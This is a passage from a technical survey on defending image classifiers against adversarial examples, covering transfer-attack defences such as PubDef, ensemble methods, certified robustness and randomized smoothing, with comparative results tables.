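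Such an attacker has finitely many options, each pairing a public model with an algorithm, so one can analyse the contest as a game. With four public models and plain PGD, there are four possible attacks. Suppose the defender trains four networks, one against each attack, and picks among them at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, both sides have a best mix of choices, and when both use theirs, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked images correctly.

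A single network that trains on all four attacks does much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them. We know of no efficient way to find the best strategy in this second game, where the defender can choose any parameters, so in practice the defender relies on heuristics. At each step, the network trains on clean images and on images from one attack chosen at random. On ImageNet, using all the attacks and giving more weight to those that currently caused the highest loss worked slightly better.

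The loss looks much like that of adversarial training, but the altered images come from fixed public models, so they do not depend on the parameters of the network being trained. The defender can therefore generate them once, in advance. The paper estimates that a 50-epoch run takes about half the total computation of adversarial training.

The choice of public models matters more than their number. For CIFAR-10, the defender takes one from each of four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, models adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and models trained to tolerate corruptions such as blur. Leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered robust accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-tolerant one lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.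 Four public models picked at random, regardless of group, gave an average robust accuracy of 62.9%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves.

The evaluation combined 24 public models with 11 algorithms to make 264 attacks, and reported accuracy under the most successful one. The comparison model in the second row was the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture on RobustBench. All figures are percentages.

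| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| Training on public-model attacks | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

On ImageNet, this defence was as accurate under the worst of the 264 attacks as the adversarially trained network was on unaltered images, although it was trained on only three of those attacks. Its accuracy was at least 70.6% against those three and 7.6 points lower against the worst of the attacks it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding drop was 1.7 points.

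Two details weaken the ImageNet result as a test of unknown surrogates. First, the selection procedure tested a first version of the defence against attacks from every public model and swapped in a model whose attacks worked well, so the "unseen" models had some influence on the training. No swap was necessary on CIFAR-10. Second, the worst attack reported is a single pair of attack method and source model, applied to the whole test set. An attacker who could submit all 264 versions of each image would do better, as Mamede and colleagues showed for deepfake detectors.

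The public-model defence fails when the attacker has more access than it assumes. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. The Square attack, with 1,000 queries, reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each query raised accuracy under Square to 79.8% for the public-model defence and 78.9% for adversarial training, with clean accuracies of 88.9% and 85.0%. However, that test used the standard Square attack, and an attacker who expected the noise could try to average it out.

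The most serious gap for a defender who does not know the surrogate is *PubDef*'s assumption that attackers cannot train one. *PubDef* concedes that a determined and well-funded attacker could assemble a training set and get past the defence. Its training method is also public, so such an attacker could use it to produce a surrogate with the same strengths and weaknesses as the target. The later studies of defended surrogates make this more worrying, because they show that transfer depends on the surrogate's defence matching the target's. None of them tested a surrogate trained on public-model attacks, so the size of the danger is unknown.

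### Why two studies of the same network disagree

The 36.2% figure for adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the results of Djilani and colleagues, who found most transfer attacks nearly harmless. Both teams apparently tested the same network, the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies measure failure. *PubDef* also counts the 37% of ImageNet images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The worst attack lowers accuracy from 63.0% to 36.2%, so it makes the network misclassify about 43% of the images it had classified correctly. That is still more than ten times the comparable success rates of 1–4% in the other study.

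Differences in surrogates and reporting explain some of the remaining gap. Djilani and colleagues obtained their low rates with ordinary surrogates and reported every attack separately. The other figure came from 24 models, six of them adversarially trained, and counted only the most damaging pair. But even with a robust surrogate, Djilani and colleagues never exceeded 14.4% on the ResNet-18 from the same family, which is less robust to white-box attack than the ResNet-50. Better surrogates alone are therefore unlikely to raise the rate to 43%.

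The most likely explanation for the remainder is that one of the 24 surrogates was the target. *PubDef* lists Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 among its ImageNet surrogates, and an attack built and tested on the same network is a white-box attack. *PubDef* defines a transfer attack as one whose target is not among the surrogates, but it does not mention removing this network from the surrogates when it was the target. The network appears to have stayed in, because its accuracy of 36.2% is close to the 34.96% that RobustBench gives for it under white-box AutoAttack, and the 43% success rate is close to the 43.8% that Djilani and colleagues measured with AutoAttack. The match also suggests that both teams used a budget of 4/255, although *PubDef* does not state its budget as a number.

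Any fairer figure for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a guess. If robust surrogates broke 14.4% of the images it gets right, as they did for the ResNet-18, its accuracy under transfer would be about 54%. Training on public-model attacks would then lead by about 9 points instead of 27. That lead would come entirely from higher clean accuracy, because the worst attack breaks a larger share of the images that the public-model defence gets right, about 20%. But the 14.4% comes from testing far fewer combinations of surrogate and attack than the 20%, and testing more would probably have raised it.

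The CIFAR-100 comparison in *PubDef* has the same flaw, because its adversarially trained network is also on the list of surrogates. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, which does not have this flaw, the adversarially trained network lost 16.5 points under the worst attack, close to the 17.2 that Fenaux and colleagues found for their best attack on defended CIFAR-10 models. The public-model defence lost only 7.5. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore looks real, at least against attackers who use only the listed public models.

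### Ensembles and training settings

If transfer depends on models sharing weaknesses, a defender might combine several models that do not share them. TRS, the ensemble method whose bound the previous section examined, penalises steep and aligned gradients among its members. An earlier method, DVERGE, trains each member on adversarial examples built from the others. *PubDef* tested both on CIFAR-10 against its 264 attacks:

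| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7 | 30.1 |
| DVERGE | 88.6 | 33.4 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| Adversarial training, one model | 85.3 | 68.8 |

Both ensembles did much worse than a single adversarially trained model, and they remained slightly behind it even when their members were adversarially trained too. One likely reason is that making the members differ from one another does not make them differ from the attacker's surrogate. A variant of TRS that trained one new model to differ from fixed public models reached 49.9%, better than plain TRS but still well below adversarial training.

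More recently, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) proposed changing only the settings of ordinary training, not the training images. Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and three similar settings. They attacked CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in one test by transfer from ten surrogates and in another with 500 queries of the Square attack.

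Lowering the learning rate made a single ResNet-18 more robust to the transfer attack but less robust to Square. At the default rate of 0.1, its accuracy was 95% on clean inputs, 0% under transfer and 26% under Square. At 0.0001, the figures were 83%, 48% and 13%. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to a low learning rate producing a less smooth model. Such a model's gradients align poorly with those of a typical smooth surrogate, but a query-based attacker needs only a small change to the input to cross its decision boundary.

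Their measurements support this better than their proof does. In the version of the TRS bound they use, a less smooth target loosens the bound on transfer. Their conclusion follows only if the loss of alignment outweighs that effect, which the bound cannot establish. All ten surrogates also had default settings. Attackers gain by matching an adversarially trained target, and they might gain here too by training a surrogate at the same low learning rate.

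Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that balance the two attacks and compared the results with adversarial training. The distributed ensemble in the table has five networks, each trained on a separate share of the data.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Transfer (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned single model | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Tuned distributed ensemble | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

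Tuning takes little compute and considerably narrows the gap under transfer. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model, but it did better against both attacks, with about one point less clean accuracy. Its 69% accuracy under transfer is almost the same as the 68.8% that *PubDef* reports on CIFAR-10, although the attacks were different.

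## What a certificate promises, and why the attacker's model drops out of it

Adversarial training gives the defender a record of attacks that failed. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has tried, because it is a proof about the target model and a set of inputs. But the proof has conditions, and what it guarantees on a test set differs from what it guarantees for an image that a live service has just received.

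### Sound and complete certifiers

Let f(x) be the label that the target gives to an image x. The target is locally robust at x, for a perturbation budget ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Mathematicians call the set of all these x′ the ball of radius ε around x, although in the ℓ∞ norm it is a cube.

A certifier is an algorithm that takes the model, the image and ε, and answers either "robust" or "not proved". It is sound if every "robust" answer is true, and complete if it answers "robust" whenever the model is robust. Some definitions, including that of Brau and colleagues, also require a complete certifier to produce a counterexample when one exists. Neither property is enough alone, because an algorithm that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "robust" is complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*,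 point out that an ordinary attack is a complete certifier if one treats its failure to find an adversarial example as proof of robustness. It is not sound, because it may miss an adversarial example that exists.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe certification as a minimisation. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Its margin is the correct label's score minus the best score among the other labels, and the model is correct throughout the ball if the smallest margin there is above zero. Suppose the smallest margin is 0.4. An attack may find an image with a margin of 0.9 and stop. A complete certifier determines that the minimum is positive. An incomplete certifier computes a lower bound on the minimum. It certifies the image if that bound is 0.1, but cannot decide either way if the bound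 is −0.3.

Complete certification is NP-complete for standard networks. Mangal and colleagues report that the best exact methods could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network. According to Li, Xie and Li, no polynomial-time certifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius, unless P = NP. Certifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete. Some are also probabilistic, and may wrongly certify an image with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%.

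Li, Xie and Li note that complete certifiers have proved small adversarially trained models to be highly robust, while most incomplete certifiers can prove little about them. A low certified accuracy for such a model may therefore only mean that the certifier is loose. Developers who want certificates usually have to train their models to be certifiable.

Mangal and colleagues argue that this need not reduce accuracy in principle. If images with different labels are at least 2ε apart, some classifier is accurate and robust on all of them, and a fast incomplete certifier can prove its robustness. They concede that the theorem does not make such a classifier easy to train, and that the classifier would need a larger network than robustness alone requires.

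### Why the surrogate does not matter

Suppose an attacker picks a surrogate s and an algorithm A, and submits the image x′ = A(s, x), which stays within the budget ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. If a sound certifier has certified the target f at x, then f(x′) = f(x).

The argument uses only the distance between x′ and x, so it holds however smooth the surrogate is, whether or not it is public, and however many surrogates the attacker uses. It holds even if the surrogate is the target itself. The bound on transfer in *TRS*, by contrast, requires facts about the surrogate that the defender does not know. Cox and Bunzel concluded that no test could cover every surrogate, but certification avoids this problem because it does not require a list of surrogates.

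This generality means that a defender who relies on certificates has to protect against a stronger attacker than the one they may face. Research on certification mainly assumes a white-box attacker, as Li, Xie and Li explain. In the experiments by Djilani and colleagues, transfer attacks from an ordinary surrogate did far less damage to an adversarially trained network than white-box attacks did, but a certificate cannot count that difference in the network's favour, because a better surrogate might remove it.

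### The order of the accuracies

If a test image is correctly classified and certified, it is correctly classified and truly robust, because the certifier is sound. If it is correctly classified and truly robust, the model also gets it right under every attack within the budget. Counting the images in each group gives

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack within the budget

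Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly. Under a white-box attack it still labels 550 correctly, and a certifier certifies 420 of those. The true number of robust images is between 420 and 550.

Suppose that transfer attacks from several public models leave 660 correct. This does not narrow the range, because the white-box attack has shown that at most 550 are robust. A new surrogate might lower the 660, even below 550 if it finds changes that the white-box attack missed, but no surrogate can lower it below 420.

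The same inequality limits what we can conclude when comparing two models. If an adversarially trained model classifies 400 images correctly under attack, the certified model is more robust on this test set, because its guaranteed minimum is higher than the other model's possible maximum. If the adversarially trained model classifies 500 correctly, either model could be more robust.

Mangal and colleagues prove that the lower bound extends from individual images to the average accuracy on new ones, whatever a norm-bounded attacker does. They assume that natural images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted change alters an image's true label. Hoeffding's inequality allows for sampling error: if 420 of 1,000 images are certified, it gives a certified accuracy of at least 38.1% on new images of the same kind, with 95% confidence.

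A certifier's test score applies only to inputs of the same kind as the test images. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a hidden trigger by poisoning 1% of the training data. When an attacker added the trigger to inputs, the share that the certifier could prove robust fell by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier was still sound, but its score on clean test images no longer predicted how often it could prove an input robust.

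### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion between norms. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r on an image with d values covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the usual budget of 8/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees nothing against ℓ2 changes larger than 0.031.

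The model's label for the clean image also has to be correct, since a certificate only proves that the label stays the same. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns one label for every input. Its predictions are all certified, but on ten equally common classes its certified robust accuracy would be 10% at any radius.

Finally, the deployed function must be the one the certifier examined. Rounding can break this condition, because the result of a long sum on a computer depends on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may fail for the deployed network.

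Combining certified models can also break the guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that consult several models in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. Suppose the first model cannot certify its answer on an image, and the second certifies "cat". The system answers "cat" and reports a certificate. After a small permitted change to the image, the first model certifies "dog", so the system answers "dog" without using the second model, which still answers "cat" as its certificate guaranteed. One such system had a claimed certified accuracy of 97%, and an attack designed for it cut its accuracy to 11%.

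### Certifying a copy of somebody else's model

A company that buys predictions from a closed service cannot inspect the model, so it might certify a copy instead. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the defender build this copy, called a surrogate. For CIFAR-10, they query the service 20 million times and train a small network to reproduce its scores. They then certify a version of this network whose output is decided by a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

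The surrogate is about as accurate as the target. In one case the surrogate scored 93.01% and the target 93.15%. But two models with those scores could disagree on almost 14% of images if they err on different ones. A certificate for the target would require the two models to agree at every point in the ball, not just on test images, and no number of queries can establish that.

If the company answers its users with the certified surrogate, the certificate applies, because the surrogate has replaced the target model. Li, Wu and colleagues also propose using the surrogate as a filter that passes certified inputs on to the target. The guarantee is then lost, because an attacker can look for an image that fools the target but not the surrogate, and the filter will let it through. Over 90% of inputs passed the filter in the experiment, but this figure doesn't measure how often the target classified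 the attacked inputs correctly.

The ordering of accuracies also points to a problem in the paper's main results. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 76% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, yet white-box ℓ∞ attacks still succeeded roughly 90% of the time or more. Both results can be true only if the attacks went beyond the certified radius, which is already eight times the usual budget. The certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 is almost identical, although the ℓ∞ ball of that radius contains changes up to 55 times as long. The ℓ∞ radii are therefore probably on a different scale.

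A second possible cause is that the method searches heuristically for the smallest change at which its proof fails, and reports the size of the change it finds as the radius. If the search misses the smallest one, the reported radius is too large, so the certifier is not strictly sound.

### Certification in training, in testing and in use

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages at which developers use certifiers. In certified training, the loss includes the certifier's bound or an approximation of it. This makes later proofs easier but guarantees nothing by itself. On a test set, the certifier measures certified robust accuracy and can run slowly. At inference, it checks each incoming image, and if the check fails, the system gives no answer or refers the image to a person.

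At inference the defender never sees the clean image. Suppose it receives an image z, and the certifier proves the model f robust at z with radius ε. If the attacker's budget is also ε, the original image x is within ε of z, so the certificate covers x and f(x) = f(z). Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, add that when the attacker's changes are not symmetric, the certifier has to check the reverse changes. If an attacker can insert words into a text, the certifier has to check deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

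An inference check and a test-set score therefore give different guarantees. In the example with 1,000 images, a model that always answers gets at least 420 right under any attack within the budget, and up to 580 wrong. A model that answers only when the check passes gets at most 300 wrong, because every answer it gives matches its answer on the clean image, and it mislabels only 300 clean images. But it may decline to answer most of the time.

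An attacker can deliberately make a certified defence reject an input that the model would classify correctly. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen even with a complete certifier. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the nearest image that the model labels differently is 1.5ε from the original. No permitted attack can change the label, but the attacker can move the image by ε towards the decision boundary. The image is then only 0.5ε from the boundary, so the check at radius ε fails. To prevent this, the model has to be robust out to 2ε around the original.

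Inference checks can also require a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues say a voting certificate takes 2,000 runs of the model per image, and they propose a test that needs only 51 in total. In one ImageNet experiment, with a small ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 56% of images passed this test, while the full method certified 70%. The test's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average. At most 5% of future inputs will pass with a label that an attack has changed, which could be about 9% of the inputs that pass. The guarantee still doesn't depend on the attacker's surrogate model, but the average is over ordinary inputs, so an attacker who picks images on which the test is weak could succeed more often.

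### Can a certificate reveal an attack?

Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate for a received image does not show whether somebody has already attacked it. The certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest image with a different label, and an adversarial example can also be far from any such image. Suppose a clean picture is 0.2 from the boundary on the "cat" side, and an attacker moves it by 0.5, to a point 0.3 beyond the boundary on the "dog" side. A certifier can then prove that the label "dog" is stable within 0.3. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced such certificates for mislabelled images by making large changes that were hard to see.

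Mangal and colleagues prove that an image which passes an inference check is not an adversarial example, but their theorem assumes that the attacker's budget is no larger than the radius checked. In the example, the attacker moved the picture by 0.5 and the certificate reached only 0.3, so the theorem does not apply. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to be within the certified bound. Even then, the certificate shows only that no permitted alteration changed the label, not whether somebody altered the image.

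The objection therefore applies to inference, particularly to reading a certified radius as a measure of how trustworthy an image is. A defender has to set the budget on other grounds before checking whether the certified radius is at least that large. The objection does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, where the evaluator knows the labels and knows that the images are clean. Mangal and colleagues' case for certification covers both uses but is stronger for the test set, because the evaluator does not have to guess whether an image has already been attacked.

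Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates help attackers by showing them where adversarial examples cannot be. This helps an attacker who can query the service, but a transfer attacker who never contacts it learns nothing about the target's certificates. A service can reduce the risk by not disclosing the radii.

They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection. They call the likely result "security theater", and they reject the argument that some protection is better than none, because buyers may not understand the limits. They infer this from how researchers present certificates, so it is a prediction about buyers and does not count against the proofs.

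## Randomized smoothing: certifying by a vote over noisy copies

Certifiers that analyse a network's internal workings scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids that analysis by changing the model. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote, and computing it requires only the vote counts. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a provable defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius around an image within which the vote counts guarantee that the label cannot change.

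### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian, so every pixel value gets its own independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The defender chooses σ. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

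R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out the attacker's small change.

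### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and the base classifier f gives label A to 90% of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts all its noisy copies by δ too. The defender wants to know how far A's share can fall, but knows nothing about f except the 90% figure.

Cohen and colleagues answer this by finding the worst classifier that fits the 90%. It gives label B to the points whose probability the shift raises most, which are those furthest in the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. For A to get 90% of the original cloud, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the image, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

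Only the distance along δ now matters, so the problem has one dimension. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, A's share under the worst classifier is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of 0.3 reduces A's share from 90% to 75%. At 0.64 the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, and the vote is tied. Any other classifier that fits the 90% keeps a larger share for A, so no attack with a smaller shift can change the winner.

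The flat-boundary classifier also shows why nobody can improve the formula without more information. It could be the base classifier, and a shift just beyond R would then change the vote. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise describes this radius as the tightest available from the class probabilities alone.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The certification procedure has four steps:

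1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a much larger number of fresh copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 4 simplifies the formula by assuming that a single rival label gets all the remaining votes. The certificate stays valid, but its radius can be much smaller than the full formula would give. If pA is 0.6 and the strongest rival has only 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, and the simplified one gives 0.13.

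The number of copies also limits the certified radius. If all n votes agree, the defender can claim only that pA is at least α^(1/n), at an error rate of α. With 100,000 unanimous votes and an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. Even a base classifier that returns the same label for every input, and so has an infinite true radius, would be certified only to 3.81σ. The table shows the certified radius at σ = 0.5 for two vote shares.

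| Noisy copies | 90% of votes agree | All votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

A defender who needs only a modest radius can therefore use about a thousand copies. Very large samples matter mainly for radii near the limit.

The defender can use even fewer copies when labelling an image without computing a radius. In an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25, labelling took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, and the smoothed classifier was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images because the leading label was not far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

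As with other inference checks, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still force abstentions. The attacker makes the top two labels nearly tied, so a vote over a finite number of copies is often inconclusive. The remedy is again to certify a radius larger than the attacker's budget.

### Using a network that somebody else trained

The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier's architecture, size or training. Cullen and colleagues add that smoothing changes only the steps before the first layer and after the last, and that the noisy copies can run in parallel. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had got to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

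The certificate is useless if the base classifier fails on noisy images. Ordinary networks are not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise of the same σ as in smoothing. In 2019, Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, using attacks on the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Adversarial training can therefore be part of a certified defence as well as an alternative to one.

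In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the proof needs no change. Their purpose-built denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in stages, and they learn to do this at every noise level. For each noisy copy, the defender finds the stage whose noise level matches σ, uses the model to estimate the clean image, and passes that estimate to the classifier. Without further training of either network, a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and BEiT, an image classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy,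 reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

Training on many noise levels seems to be what makes diffusion models good at this. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier was right on 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and on 72.3% of those cleaned by a standard diffusion model. Running the standard diffusion process through all its stages made things worse, because the model invented sharp details that were not in the original. (A different multi-stage process without added randomness did better than the single step.)

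Larger pretrained classifiers also account for part of the improvement over earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, replacing the transformer, pretrained on a much larger dataset, with a network trained only on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. Diffusion denoising was weak at high noise levels. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method.

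### ImageNet results from 2025

Two groups have since tried to fix the mismatch between the denoiser and the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They search for noise that makes these errors as harmful as possible and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. This is a form of adversarial training that searches over the noise instead of the attacker's change to the image.

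Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) do without the separate denoiser in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They train one network to produce similar internal responses to versions of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to output labels. Classifying each noisy copy then takes only one run of a fairly small network.

A third approach, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), adjusts the noise level σ to each image. Low noise preserves accuracy but limits the certified radius, high noise does the opposite, and the best σ varies widely between images. A defender can't simply try several values and keep the largest radius, because an attacked image might lead to a different σ and hence a different classifier. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the choice of σ is constant throughout the certified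 ball, so they use a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the models' error probabilities add up. They also formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

The table compares these methods on ImageNet. Accuracies are percentages, and clean accuracy is the best that each method achieved.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Noisy copies | Time per image |
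|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 100,000 | 110 s |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 10,000 | about 8 min |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 | 10,000 | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 100,000 | 101 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 10,000 | not reported |
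| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | 10,000 | not reported |

The times come from different graphics processors. The eight-minute figure assumes that the 1.5 seconds Carlini and colleagues report is the time for a whole batch of 32. Lei and colleagues measured just under four minutes for the same method with a smaller classifier.

The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 test images. This gives the 74% result at radius 0.5 a margin of error of about nine percentage points, making it statistically indistinguishable from the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The ten-point lead at radius 1.0 is borderline significant. When both methods used the same small classifier, the new fine-tuning certified 74% and fine-tuning on random noise certified 68%, which suggests a real but modest gain.

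Lei and colleagues report beating Carlini's method at every radius, but they re-ran that method with a classifier that has only 81.35% clean accuracy. Their deeper network scores below Carlini's original figures at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and slightly above them at 2.0. Their clearer achievement is speed, with certification taking six seconds. That is fast enough to check an occasional important image, but not a stream of video.

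The per-image noise of Sun and colleagues helps a defender who wants reasonable results at many radii from a single model, but it is less useful to one who has a single fixed radius. They report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but these are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varies the noise. In their ImageNet table, at every radius tested, one of two fixed noise levels did better than the adaptive system. At radius 0.5, for example, σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% and the adaptive system 60.6%.

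### Accuracy lost to noise

Most of the methods in the table use a different σ for different radii, so a defender can't have both the best clean accuracy and the largest radius. When Carlini and colleagues smoothed BEiT, its clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. With 10,000 copies, smoothing at σ = 0.25 can't certify any radius above 0.80, however good the classifier, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero.

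(The same limit reveals a slip in Cohen and colleagues' summary table, which attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. No certificate at that noise level can exceed 1.91. Carlini and colleagues list the result with a clean accuracy of 44%, which is the figure for σ = 1.0.)

Some methods recover certified accuracy by using more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure (2022) denoises each copy several times and takes a vote among the results. In tests by Lei and colleagues, increasing the number of denoising runs from one to five raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.0% to 64.6%, but also raised the time per image from 17 to 52 minutes.

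*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that such voting can raise certified accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. This could happen because voting makes the classifier more accurate on easy images and less accurate on hard ones. If it is right 70% of the time on denoised versions of an easy image, the majority of five independent versions is right 84% of the time, so the certified radius grows. If it is right only 40% of the time on a harder image, with one rival label, the majority is right 32% of the time.

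### The cost of sampling

Certification takes enough computation to limit research as well as deployment. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Several groups have reduced the number of noisy copies by adjusting it for each image or by using better confidence intervals. Both methods keep the guarantee, but every image still needs many runs of the network.

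*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) removes most of those runs. Its method runs the network once on the clean image and approximates the network's response to noise with a straight-line formula. From this, the method derives a probability distribution over the labels' scores, draws samples from that distribution, and counts how often each label wins. Drawing these samples takes little computation because there are only as many scores as labels. Certification took almost ten times less computation on ordinary hardware, and was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4.

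The speed puts the guarantee at some risk. The samples come from an approximation of the network, and the confidence interval accounts for their randomness but not for the approximation error. If the approximation overstates pA, the radius will be too large, and drawing more samples will not correct it. The straight-line formula is accurate for small amounts of noise, but smoothing noise is not small. With σ = 0.25, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14. Lin and colleagues justify their certificates theoretically, but a defender should want a proven limit on the approximation error before treating the radius as a guarantee.

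### A guarantee with a small chance of error

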